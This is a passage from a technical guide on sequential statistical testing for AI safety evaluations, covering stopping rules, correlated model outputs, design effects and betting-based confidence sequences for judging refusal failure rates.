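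This decision rule doesn't determine when to stop sampling. The psychologist John Kruschke recommended stopping when the interval reaches a target width and only then looking for a verdict. Kazin proposes a dual criterion, under which sampling continues until the interval is narrow enough and supports a verdict, or until the budget runs out.

Kazin compared the options by simulating 5,000 series of up to 1,500 flips of a fair coin. The region of practical equivalence was 45% to 55% heads, and the target width was eight points.

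| Stop when the interval | Fair coin wrongly rejected | No verdict | Median number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict | 6% | 2% | 521 |
| Is narrow enough | 0% | 62% | 599 |
| Is narrow enough and gives a verdict | 0% | 2% | 627 |

The dual criterion looks good here because a fair coin, which is in the exact centre of the region, is an easy case. Reaching the target width takes about 600 flips, and the evaluator would then have to see about 59% heads to reject the coin. That is more than four standard errors from the true rate of 50%.

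A coin that comes up heads 55% of the time is much harder to judge. It is at the edge of the region, so rejecting it still counts as an error. The first rule rejects it in about 30% of runs and the dual criterion in about 10%. But the dual criterion reaches a verdict in only 19% of runs, so about half of its verdicts are wrong.

A larger budget wouldn't solve this. A 95% interval checked after every flip will eventually exclude any given value, including the true one. With unlimited flips, nearly every run would end in a verdict, and about half of those verdicts would be wrong. Wald's test avoids the problem by leaving a gap between *p*₀ and *p*₁ and limiting errors only when the true rate is outside that gap. Kazin simulated true rates from 50% to 80%, so the error rates for failure rates near 1% would need a separate calculation.

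### Choosing which prompt to run next

Precision can also guide which prompts to test. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a separate posterior for each prompt's refusal rate to estimate how many prompts exceed a threshold, such as 95%. Before each trial, their program calculates which prompt's next answer should most reduce the uncertainty in that count, and runs that prompt. The method allocates a budget of trials among prompts but has no rule for stopping.

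A test of the method used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and stored answers from GPT-4o mini. At a threshold of 95%, the method saved no trials compared with running each prompt in turn, but at thresholds of 80% or lower, it reached the same accuracy with 54% to 84% fewer trials.

The difference arises because a higher refusal rate takes more answers to establish. With the prior in these experiments, a prompt needs 38 refusals in a row before the posterior gives a 95% probability that its refusal rate is above 95%. For a threshold of 80%, nine are enough. GPT-4o mini refused most of the prompts almost every time, so at the higher threshold nearly all of them needed many more answers and there was little to gain by choosing among them. Safety evaluators are likely to want high thresholds, so they may often face this situation.

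The separate posteriors are useful even when they save no trials. Kher and colleagues found a 90% probability that at least one of the harmful prompts had a refusal rate below 2%, which a precise average over all 100 prompts would not show.

The program returns to uncertain prompts more often, so the raw share of failures doesn't estimate the failure rate for the population named in the plan. The evaluator has to estimate each prompt's rate first and then average over prompts, and shouldn't treat the results as ordinary trials in Wald's test.

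### Does Bayesian stopping need a correction?

Evaluators who use ordinary significance tests have to correct for repeated looks at the data, but many Bayesians say they don't have to, because the posterior depends only on the data and the prior. Two evaluators with the same prior who see the same 100 results should reach the same posterior, even if one planned 100 trials and the other stopped because the results looked good.

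Pilditch relies on this argument, known as the stopping rule principle, for optstop's group estimates. He notes that it doesn't strictly cover the estimates for single prompts, because their prior depends on the data, but that the prior's influence fades as answers accumulate. Kazin likewise says that the dual criterion needs no correction for repeated looks at the data. Kher and colleagues say that their posterior remains valid when earlier results determine the next prompt.

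They are right about the posterior, provided the model and the prior are sound. But the stopping rule affects how often verdicts are wrong in the long run, as Kazin's own simulations show. The three stopping rules in the table use the same posterior and decision rule, yet one wrongly rejected a fair coin 6% of the time and the other two never did.

The running example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose an evaluator assumes that half of all models fail 1% of the time and the other half 5%, and stops testing on reaching 95% certainty about which half a model belongs to. Because the starting odds are even, 95% certainty means a likelihood ratio of 19 or 1/19. These are the boundaries of Wald's test, so the Bayesian rule has the same error rates, 4.99% and 2.9%.

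Now suppose the evaluator assumes that only one model in ten is bad. The odds already favour clearing, so 19 trials without a failure are enough for 95% certainty that the model is good. If the assumption is correct, then among 1,000 models the evaluator clears nearly all of the 900 good ones and about 46 of the 100 bad ones, which have a 5% failure rate. Just under 5% of the cleared models are bad, so the Bayesian guarantee holds. If half of the models are in fact bad, 31% of the cleared models are bad.

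The posterior therefore describes the models that were cleared, and it depends on the prior, whereas the limit α doesn't depend on the prior. A plan that must clear no more than 5% of bad models can't rely on the posterior alone.

Stricter thresholds can reconcile the two approaches. Kazin reports a simulation by Kruschke that used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The test stopped once the evidence favoured either hypothesis by three to one, and it wrongly rejected a fair coin just over 20% of the time. If the hypothesis under test specifies a single value and is true, the Bayes factor against it has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 3 and at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks the results.

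Credible intervals don't come with such a general guarantee, but confidence sequences, a different kind of interval, do. An evaluator who wants to stop on credible intervals can still calculate or simulate, before testing, how often the whole procedure, including the cap on trials, would clear a model with a 5% failure rate and flag one with a 1% failure rate. If either figure is above its limit, the evaluator can require a narrower interval or a higher level of certainty and check again.

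## When outputs are correlated

All the error rates calculated so far assume that the trials are independent, but repeated samples from a language model often aren't. Two answers that share a prompt, a conversation or a server may fail together, in which case the second adds less evidence than Wald's test assumes.

Whether correlation matters depends on what the verdict covers. If it covers a single phishing request, answers given in new conversations are independent, or nearly independent. If it covers phishing requests in general, answers to the same wording are correlated, because the model fails on some wordings more often than others. It is therefore more likely to fail on a wording it has already failed on than on a new one drawn at random.

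### Where correlation comes from

| What the trials share | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| A prompt | A few prompts produce most of the failures |
| An idea, in different words | Failures bunch by idea, although every prompt looks different |
| A conversation or memory | Failures come in streaks, or stop after the first one |
| A random seed or a cache | Answers repeat word for word |
| A batch on the server | The same prompt gets a different label in a different batch, or failures bunch by batch |

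An evaluator can look for these patterns only if the log records each trial's prompt, idea, conversation, seed, batch and position in time.

Paraphrases are an easily overlooked source of correlation. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts written from only 1,452 harmful ideas. Repeating its main analysis with 1,410 clusters instead of individual prompts barely changed the effect (0.80 instead of 0.82). A large effect can remain after this correction, but a verdict that depends on a few failures may change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 units in one of its measurements.

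Outputs are most strongly correlated when they are identical. Larsen found that at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical answers to 73% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. For most prompts, then, the last four Llama samples repeat the first. A cache that returns stored replies has the same effect at any temperature.

Having the judge rate the same output again is also no substitute for new trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were typically worth between one and two independent ratings.

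### Evidence from repeated prompts

Broadwater calls his method Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, after the practice of heating or shaking electronic parts to make them fail sooner. The evaluator sends the same prompts many times and raises the sampling temperature to bring out failures. In a calibration run on Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0, counting any answer that wasn't both safe and coherent as a failure.

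In the main experiment, failure rates differed widely across the 18 risk categories, and no model had a low rate in all of them. Broadwater reports that the estimates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests stopping once they do. This is a sensible way to save money, but a settled estimate for these 90 prompts can still be wrong for the population they came from. The rates for individual prompts can also be imprecise even after the average settles. For a prompt that fails 5% of the time, 50 samples give a standard error of about three percentage points.

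Broadwater warns that shared model state, temporary server effects and rate limits could also correlate the answers, which would make the stated uncertainty too small. He calculated the intervals for his comparison of temperatures by resampling whole prompts, which does allow for differences between prompts.

Failures were strongly concentrated in Larsen's data. Among the 454 prompt-model pairs with at least one compliant answer in twenty, half had a compliance rate of about 50% or more. If compliance had been spread evenly over all prompts, almost none would have come near that rate. Llama 3.1 8B complied 45.9% of the time on the 112 copyright-related prompts, compared with 5.9% on the full set of 876. If both figures come from the same judge's labels, the copyright-related prompts account for nearly all of the model's compliant answers.

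Kaur points to a similar sign in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. One of the four prompts the card lists as failures drew a bad response in about half of its samples.

### Evidence from batches

A server usually processes several requests together. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. This difference in rounding occasionally turns a refusal into compliance or the reverse. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an ICML workshop paper, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions and counted how many labels changed.

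In the first experiment, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, batching changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on ordinary capability questions. A reviewer read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16%, close to the rate for capability questions. A larger experiment with 15 models found no general difference between safety and capability labels. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the opposite by 159 to 81, and the share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models.

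Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch, and found no overall effect. However, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, which is larger than the gap between 1% and 5% in the running example. Of the 31 labels that flipped, 28 moved towards unsafe answers. Kadadekar then reran 55 suspect cases with vLLM, a common program for serving models. Twenty-two labels changed under its standard settings, and none changed with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch.

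These experiments show that a batch can change an answer, but they don't measure whether answers in the same batch fail together, which would harm a sequential test. The effect also looks small for most models. If 0.16% of answers changed, all from refusal to compliance, the failure rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points. A change of 2.39%, as in the most sensitive model, would matter more, although those labels weren't corrected by hand. Kadadekar advises testing refusals at the batch setting that the deployed model will use. Spreading the trials over many batches also helps.

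### Three samples per prompt

Sharing a prompt can do far more damage. Suppose that 5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, so the average failure rate is 5% and the evaluator should not clear the model. The evaluator samples each prompt three times in a row and counts every answer as a trial. Wald's test clears the model after 72 trials without a failure, but those 72 trials cover only 24 prompts. The chance that all 24 are harmless is

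0.95²⁴ = 29%.

A few more models fail on one prompt but recover enough to be cleared later, which brings the exact false clearance rate to 30.9%, compared with the 5% the plan allowed.

Correlated outputs also cause more false alarms for good models. Suppose only 1% of prompts always fail, which is an acceptable failure rate. Each of these prompts produces three failures in a row, and if one is among the first 16 prompts, the test flags the model on those failures alone. The false alarm rate is 16.9%, compared with 2.9% for independent trials.

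More samples per prompt make this worse. With ten per prompt, the 72 trials cover only eight prompts, and a model that fails on 5% of prompts will pass all eight 66% of the time.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Real prompts are seldom all-or-nothing. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how close they come to it. It is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between prompts:

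ρ = (variance of the failure rate between prompts) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the average failure rate. If all prompts have the same rate, ρ is 0. If some always fail and the rest never do, ρ is 1. If 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, the average rate is again 5%, the variance between prompts is 0.0225, and ρ is 0.0225/0.0475 = 0.47.

More intuitively, once one answer to a prompt has failed, the chance that another answer to the same prompt also fails is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). In the last example this is 50%, as expected.

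With *m* answers per prompt, the variance of the average failure rate is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With three answers per prompt and ρ = 0.47, the design effect is 1.95, so 72 trials give about as much information as 37 independent ones. Even a small correlation can produce a large design effect when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4.

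Several recent papers report measured values. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies when language models name individual people. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) uses questions about industrial maintenance, many of them built from the same rule.

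| Source | Trials per cluster | ρ | Design effect | What 100 trials are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 17 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | about 25 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 19 |
| Zhou, Wen and colleagues (median) | 5 | 0.74 | 4.0 | 25 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* (mean) | about 45 | 0.90 | about 40 | 2 or 3 |

None of these values is for refusals. The sycophancy figure is the closest in subject, but each of its clusters mixes answers from eight model variants, so it probably understates the correlation between repeated answers from one model. Larsen's copyright figures permit a rough estimate. If 13% of prompts draw compliance 46% of the time and the rest almost never do, ρ is at least 0.4. With ρ at 0.4, Broadwater's 9,000 answers per model would be equivalent to only about 220 independent ones. Sampling more answers to the same 90 prompts could not raise the effective sample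 size above 225, because it can't exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ.

The correlation also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, but only 4% in how many ideas they contained. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a value of ρ estimated from a test that scores something else.

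When ideas are also paraphrased, the variance has three parts: differences between ideas, between wordings of an idea, and between answers to one wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a similar split. More answers reduce only the last part, more wordings reduce the last two, and only new ideas reduce all three. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the effects of fixed choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method, don't shrink with more samples.

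*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) treats a high ρ as desirable, because an agent that gives the same result every time is consistent. That consistency also makes repeated trials nearly useless as additional evidence.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues pooled all the runs as if they were independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on the 99 problems themselves.

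### Why the correction is only a rough guide

Running Wald's test as usual and multiplying the required number of trials by the design effect gives a rough idea of how many trials are needed, but it doesn't restore the test's error limits.

The design effect describes the variance of a total at a fixed sample size, but a sequential test can stop at any point, possibly partway through the answers to a prompt, and its error rates depend on the whole path of the score. Variance is also a poor summary when failures are rare, because the chance of seeing no failures can differ widely between cases with the same design effect. For example, suppose there are four prompts with 18 answers each, an average failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.47. If 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, the chance of no failures in 72 answers is 66%. If the prompts' failure rates instead follow a beta distribution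 (a standard distribution for probabilities) with the same average and ρ, the chance is 47%.

Kaur likewise calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and advises evaluators not to calculate an exact confidence interval from it. Kaur's reporting template still has fields for the correlation and the effective sample size.

### Negative correlation

Trials can also be negatively correlated, so that a failure on one makes failures on others less likely. This happens when an evaluator draws prompts from a fixed list without replacement. If 5 prompts on a list of 100 always fail, the chance that the first 72 draws include none of them is only 0.13%, compared with 2.5% for independent draws. Negative correlation of this kind spreads failures evenly and usually makes wrong verdicts rarer. It can also make a test longer, because the score may stay between the boundaries when failures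 come at regular intervals.

Negative correlation between answers to the same prompt has a limited effect when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5%, the correlation ρ can't be lower than −0.053, so with three answers per prompt the design effect is at least 0.89. Shortening the test to account for this would save little.

Memory between trials is more dangerous. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time until its first failure, then remembers that failure and refuses every later request. The test would record at most one failure and would always clear the model, at trial 72 with no failures or at trial 112 with one. Users who start new conversations would still face a 5% failure rate. The evaluator has to erase the model's memory between trials or count the whole conversation as one trial.

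Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels out much of the variation between prompts, because hard prompts are hard for both models. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt and notes that its design effect would correct such comparisons in the wrong direction.

### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

Two answers per prompt are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a pilot has 200 prompts with two answers each. Four prompts fail both times, 12 fail once and 184 never fail. That makes 20 failures in 400 answers, or 5%. Of the 20 failing answers, 8 have a partner that also failed, which is 40%. Setting *p* + ρ(1 − *p*) equal to 0.40 gives

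ρ = (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.37.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues use a more general formula. They take the variance of the observed rates across prompts and subtract the part that randomness in the answers would produce on its own. This formula also gives 0.37 here. With three answers per prompt, the design effect would be 1.74.

The estimate depends heavily on the four prompts that failed twice. If two of them had failed only once, ρ would be 0.19. In the programming data, two or three runs on half the problems predicted ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1, but those models failed on 13% to 69% of their runs. A model with a 1% failure rate would produce about four failures in the whole pilot, too few to estimate ρ.

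If the evaluator samples ten more answers to each failing prompt, the share of those answers that fail is a better estimate of *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), though it still comes from only a few prompts. A pilot without failures provides no information about ρ, so the cautious assumption is that ρ equals 1. The main test should exclude the pilot's answers, because the evaluator used them to design it.

### Remedies and their price

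The best remedy is to use a new prompt for every trial. If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from a large collection and samples one answer to it, the trials are independent with failure rate *p*, however unevenly failures are spread over the collection. Wald's test then works as described earlier. It needs no extra answers, but each answer needs its own prompt. Clearing a model that produces no failures takes 72 prompts, and a model with a 1% failure rate needs 113 on average. Paraphrases of an old idea and old conversations don't count as new prompts.

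If the collection of prompts is small, the evaluator should use every prompt once before repeating any. With 100 prompts, a clean model reaches trial 72 before the first repeat.

An evaluator who wants several answers per prompt can instead make the prompt the unit. With three answers, the trial is a failure if any of them fails, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ now describe the share of prompts that fail at least once in three attempts. A model with a 5% failure rate per answer fails on between 5% of prompts (if ρ = 1) and 14.3% (if ρ = 0). Keeping *p*₁ at 5% therefore still protects against false clearance. A model with a 1% failure rate per answer fails on between 1% and 2.97% of prompts. If *p*₀ stays at 1%, a good model whose failures are spread evenly ends up in the indifference zone, and the test clears it only about 37% of the time. Raising *p*₀ to 2.97% protects every such model but nearly doubles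 the length of the test.

This remedy uses as many prompts as the first one and at least three times as many answers. It makes sense mainly when the evaluator cares about people who try a request several times, since it catches prompts on which the model fails only occasionally.

The last option is to build the clustering into the likelihood. For each prompt, the evaluator calculates how probable its number of failures is at *p*₁ and at *p*₀, given ρ, and multiplies the likelihood ratio by the result. The beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for clustered prompts, assumes that the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution. With three answers per prompt and ρ = 0.5, a prompt that fails once multiplies the ratio by 4.7, and a prompt that fails all three times multiplies it by only 5.3. A test that assumed independence would multiply it by 125. Clean prompts also count for less,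 so clearing takes longer:

| ρ | Chance that a 5% model passes 24 prompts (72 answers) without a failure | Clean prompts the corrected test needs | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 4.9% | 30 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 40 | 120 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 72 | 216 |

The corrected test can save money when prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one. At ρ = 0.5, it clears a clean model with 40 prompts and 120 answers, instead of 72 prompts and 72 answers. This is cheaper if a new prompt costs more than 1.5 times as much as an answer.

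Zhou, Wen and colleagues give a formula for the number of answers per prompt that makes an estimate as precise as possible for a given budget. It can be written as

√((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a prompt / cost of an answer).

If ρ is 0.5 and a prompt costs as much as ten answers, the best number of answers per prompt is about three. This formula is designed for a precise estimate rather than a quick verdict, so it is only a starting point for a sequential test.

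Wald's boundaries remain valid for such a likelihood. Grossi and Lops (2008), in *Sequential detection of Markov targets with trajectory estimation*, a paper on radar, note that the bounds on the two error rates hold under very general conditions, including for dependent observations. The other guarantees, such as the smallest average number of trials, don't automatically hold. Grossi and Lops had to prove these separately for their radar model, and the test is optimal only in the limit of very small error rates.

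All of this holds only if the likelihood describes the clustering correctly. If the evaluator assumes ρ is 0.2 but each prompt either always or never produces a failure, a model that fails on 5% of prompts gets through the required 30 prompts without a failure 21% of the time. An evaluator who has to reuse prompts and can't justify a value for ρ should assume it is 1, or use a test that stays valid under dependence.

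## Tests that do not assume independent trials

Tests that can stay valid when trials are dependent come largely from testing by betting, a field that *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews. These tests measure the evidence against a hypothesis by the money someone would make betting against it. An evaluator can check the winnings after every trial and stop at any point. The tests require a weaker condition than independence, but repeated prompts can break that condition too.

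### Betting against a 5% failure rate

Suppose a bettor doubts that the model in the running example fails at least 5% of the time. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each trial, stakes part of the money on a non-failure. The odds are fair for a failure rate of exactly 5%, so a stake of 95 cents wins 5 cents. If the bettor always stakes 80% of the money, a non-failure multiplies the total by (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁), or about 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by *p*₀/*p*₁, or 0.2.

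Let *r* be the probability that the next trial fails, given everything that has happened so far. The expected multiplier is

*r* × *p*₀/*p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁) = 1 + (*r* − *p*₁)(*p*₀ − *p*₁)/(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)).

Because *p*₀ is smaller than *p*₁, this is at most 1 whenever *r* is at least *p*₁. It is exactly 1 at a rate of 5%, 0.958 at 10%, and 1.034 at 1%, where the bettor can expect to gain. If the claim is true at every trial, the bettor can't expect to gain, however the trials are related.

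By Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, such a bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the chance were higher, a bettor who quit on reaching $20 would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible when no bet is favourable.

The evaluator can therefore clear the model when the bettor's money reaches $20. On the logarithmic scale, the boundary is ln 20 = 2.996. The bettor has $19.48 after 72 trials without a failure and $20.30 after 73.

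A second bettor covers the other verdict by betting against the claim that the model fails at most 1% of the time. A failure now multiplies the money by 5 and a non-failure by 0.96, and the expected multiplier is

1 + (*r* − *p*₀)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)),

which is at most 1 whenever *r* is at most *p*₀. The evaluator flags the model if this bettor reaches $20.

Each bettor's money is a likelihood ratio, so each bettor reaches $20 exactly where the conservative version of Wald's test stops. An evaluator who uses that version already has the betting guarantee. The average test lengths given earlier still assume independent trials.

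Statisticians call the bettor's running total an e-process. Its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops, if the hypothesis is true. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality alone doesn't justify changing the later experiment or the betting strategy. These changes are safe if each new multiplier still has an expected value of at most 1, given everything seen so far.

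### Choosing the stake

The 80% stake gives the fastest average growth in the logarithm of the bettor's money when the model fails 1% of the time. If the model fails 2% of the time, the best stake is 60%. Staking everything is equivalent to the zero-failure test, since the bettor reaches $20 after only 59 trials without a failure but loses all the money at the first failure.

The bettor can also choose the stake during the test by estimating the failure rate from earlier trials. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (Tartakovsky, 2024) describes the equivalent likelihood-based test, an adaptive version of Wald's test that goes back to Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund. At each trial the test uses an estimate that excludes the current result, because including it would let the bettor choose the stake after seeing the outcome.

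Tartakovsky also constructs tests for dependent data by multiplying together the probability of each result given the earlier ones. These tests come close to the shortest possible average length as the error limits approach zero. However, the evaluator has to know how the results depend on one another, while the bettor needs only a limit on the failure rate.

### The rate given the past

The limit applies at every trial to the failure rate given the earlier trials. Suppose each failure raises the rate from 5% to 30% for the next ten trials, perhaps because of a temporary server fault. The failures come in bursts, but the rate never drops below 5%, so the evaluator still has at most a 5% chance of clearing the model.

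An average failure rate of 5% is not enough. Suppose 5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, and the evaluator draws one prompt and samples it 73 times. The prompt is harmless with probability 95%, and the test then clears the model. The failure rate is 5% before the first answer but zero after one non-failure, because the prompt must then be harmless. The remaining 72 bets are all favourable, so the bettor ends with an average of $19.29 instead of at most $1.

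Collecting three answers per prompt causes the same problem on a smaller scale, so the betting test doesn't correct the false clearance rate found earlier for repeated prompts. The test also fails against a model that remembers its first failure and refuses every later request, because the model's failure rate drops to zero while the memory lasts.

Anything that stays fixed for the whole test can have this effect. If a faulty server makes the model fail half its trials on one day in ten, and the model never fails on other days, the average failure rate is 5%. An evaluator who runs every trial on a single day will clear the model at least 90% of the time.

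Drawing a new prompt at random for every trial restores the guarantee for the prompt population, because the next prompt still has at least a 5% chance of producing a failure regardless of earlier results. The guarantee also holds under shared server conditions, as long as they never push that chance below 5%.

### One bet per prompt

An evaluator who wants several answers per prompt can place a single bet on all of them. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, allow bets on any result between 0 and 1, so the result can be the share of a prompt's answers that fail. Calling this share *x*, the multiplier for the first bettor becomes

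1 + 0.842 × (0.05 − *x*).

The multiplier is still 1.042 when no answer fails and 0.2 when all of them fail. With three answers, it is 0.761 if one fails and 0.481 if two fail. If the average of *x* is at least 5% for each new prompt, the expected multiplier is at most 1, however strongly the three answers are correlated.

If a model produces no failures, clearing it takes 73 prompts, or 219 answers. The corrected likelihood described earlier can need far fewer, but only if the evaluator knows the correlation. The single bet does not require an estimate of the correlation. It also keeps both reference rates as rates per answer, whereas counting a prompt as failed if any of its answers fails changes the rate being tested.

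Isolated failures count for less under this rule. It takes about seven clean prompts to offset a prompt that fails on one of three answers, compared with 39 for a prompt that fails on all three.

### Random draws from a fixed list

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, some of which may be paraphrases of each other or share a template. The evaluator can still get a guarantee for the list by choosing prompts from it at random. If each prompt has one fixed result, the only randomness is in the evaluator's choice, so similarity between prompts doesn't affect the guarantee.

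Drawing without replacement can shorten the test. If at least 5 prompts on a list of 100 fail, the chance that 45 random draws miss all of them is at most 4.6%, so the zero-failure test needs 45 prompts instead of 59. After each draw, a bettor has to recalculate the fair odds from the prompts that remain. For example, finding one of five failing prompts on the first draw leaves four among 99, so the old odds would be too generous. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend their method to this case.

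The verdict then covers only the list. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on a fixed pool of items, separates the error from sampling part of the pool from the error of treating the pool as the whole population. For the second it adds a margin of

√(ln(2/α₂)/(2*N*)),

where *N* is the size of the pool and α₂ is the share of the permitted error set aside for this step. The margin also requires the items to be independent draws from the population. With α₂ = 2.5%, it is 15 percentage points for a pool of 100 and one point for a pool of about 22,000. The formula is cautious when failures are rare, but a small benchmark can't support a precise claim about prompts in general, however many answers the evaluator collects.

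### From bets to confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. Unlike an ordinary interval, it remains valid when results are checked repeatedly. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) develop a general theory of such sequences and connect them to Wald's test.

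Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build their interval from many bettors, one for each possible failure rate. Each starts with $1 and bets that the true rate differs from the rate assigned to it. The interval consists of the rates whose bettors have not yet reached $20. The bettor assigned to the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate.

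This method doesn't require independent results, but each result must have the same expected value given the earlier ones. In one simulation, the first 250 results came from a distribution with little variation and the rest were coin flips, but the average was 50% throughout. The intervals remained valid and narrowed more slowly after the switch.

If the failure rate changes, a confidence interval can instead describe the running average of each trial's failure rate given the earlier trials. Howard and colleagues' theory applies to this average because some of their bounds depend on the rates only through their sum. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives intervals for the same kind of average, and these are approximately valid in large samples. The approximation may be poor when there are only a few failures.

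The fixed 80% stake has a similar guarantee. Whenever the rates so far average at least 5%, the expected multipliers average at most 1, so their product is at most 1. There is therefore at most a 5% chance that the bettor ever has $20 while the rates so far average at least 5%.

Changing the stakes can break this guarantee. Suppose the failure rate alternates between 10% and 0%. Someone who bets only on the second trial of each pair is certain to have $20.30 after 146 trials, even though the average rate is 5%. With changing stakes, the guarantee holds only if the rate is at least 5% at every trial.

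The running average describes only the trials that were run, which may not be what the evaluator wants to know. In the example of one prompt sampled 73 times without a failure, the failure rate is 5% for the first trial and zero for the other 72, so the average is 0.07%. An interval that excludes 5% is correct about this average but gives almost no information about other prompts.

### Four actions from two limits

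A confidence sequence gives the evaluator a lower and an upper limit after each trial. In the running example, these limits can determine all the possible actions:

| Interval for the failure rate | Action |
|---|---|
| Contains both 1% and 5% | Continue, or defer if the budget is spent |
| Upper limit below 5%, lower limit at or below 1% | Clear |
| Lower limit above 1%, upper limit at or above 5% | Flag |
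| Entirely between 1% and 5% | Defer, or take another action named in the plan |

An evaluator can clear a model whose rate is at least 5%, or flag one whose rate is at most 1%, only if the interval misses the true rate. With a 95% confidence sequence, each of these errors happens at most 5% of the time, even if the evaluator stops for an unrelated reason.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about testing explanations of what happens inside a model, uses limits in a similar way. It certifies an explanation once the relevant limit passes a required score, and lets researchers inspect the results and decide whether to continue.

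The last row of the table rarely applies if the evaluator stops at the first verdict, because the interval usually excludes one of the two reference rates before the other. Suppose every 40th trial is a failure, and the bettors divide their money evenly among all possible failure rates, betting each portion as if its rate were the true one. The interval excludes 5% at about trial 835, and the evaluator clears the model. If the evaluator continues, the interval also excludes 1% at trial 920. To defer on a middling rate, the evaluator has to make it harder to clear a model, as with the paired tests described earlier.

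### What the generality costs

The number of trials a confidence sequence needs depends heavily on how the sequence is built. The simplest versions use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives intervals of the same width for a 1% failure rate as for a 50% one, although results vary much less at 1%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses this inequality with a schedule that divides the permitted error among all future sample sizes. The schedule assigns 61% of the permitted error to the first trial and 15% to the second, although two trials are too few to reach a conclusion.

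The table shows how many trials without a failure each method needs to rule out a rate of 5%.

| Method | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| Bettor who stakes everything | 59 |
| Bettor who stakes 80% | 73 |
| Bettor who divides the money among all rates | 158 |
| Hoeffding interval in *Chance-Constrained Inference* | 1,222 |
| Hoeffding interval in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | 4,172 |

The first two methods test one chosen rate. The other three give a complete interval, which the evaluator can compare with any threshold, including one proposed after the test. That flexibility seems worth the increase from 73 trials to 158. The Hoeffding intervals require far too many trials when failures are rare.

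The formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* also has a mathematical flaw. A refinement of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that if the true rate is exactly 50%, intervals of the stated width are certain to miss it eventually. The flaw matters little for rates near 5%, where the intervals are much wider than necessary.

Weakening the independence assumption therefore adds very little work by itself. The 80% bettor needs one more clean trial than Wald's original test. Most of the extra work comes from requiring a complete interval or using a crude bound, and from having to find new prompts.

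### An audit for changes in behaviour

In their 2025 ICLR paper *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues used betting to test whether a language model's behaviour had changed since an earlier version. A company might run such an audit after further training, or a regulator might use one to check that the model in use still behaves like the one it certified.

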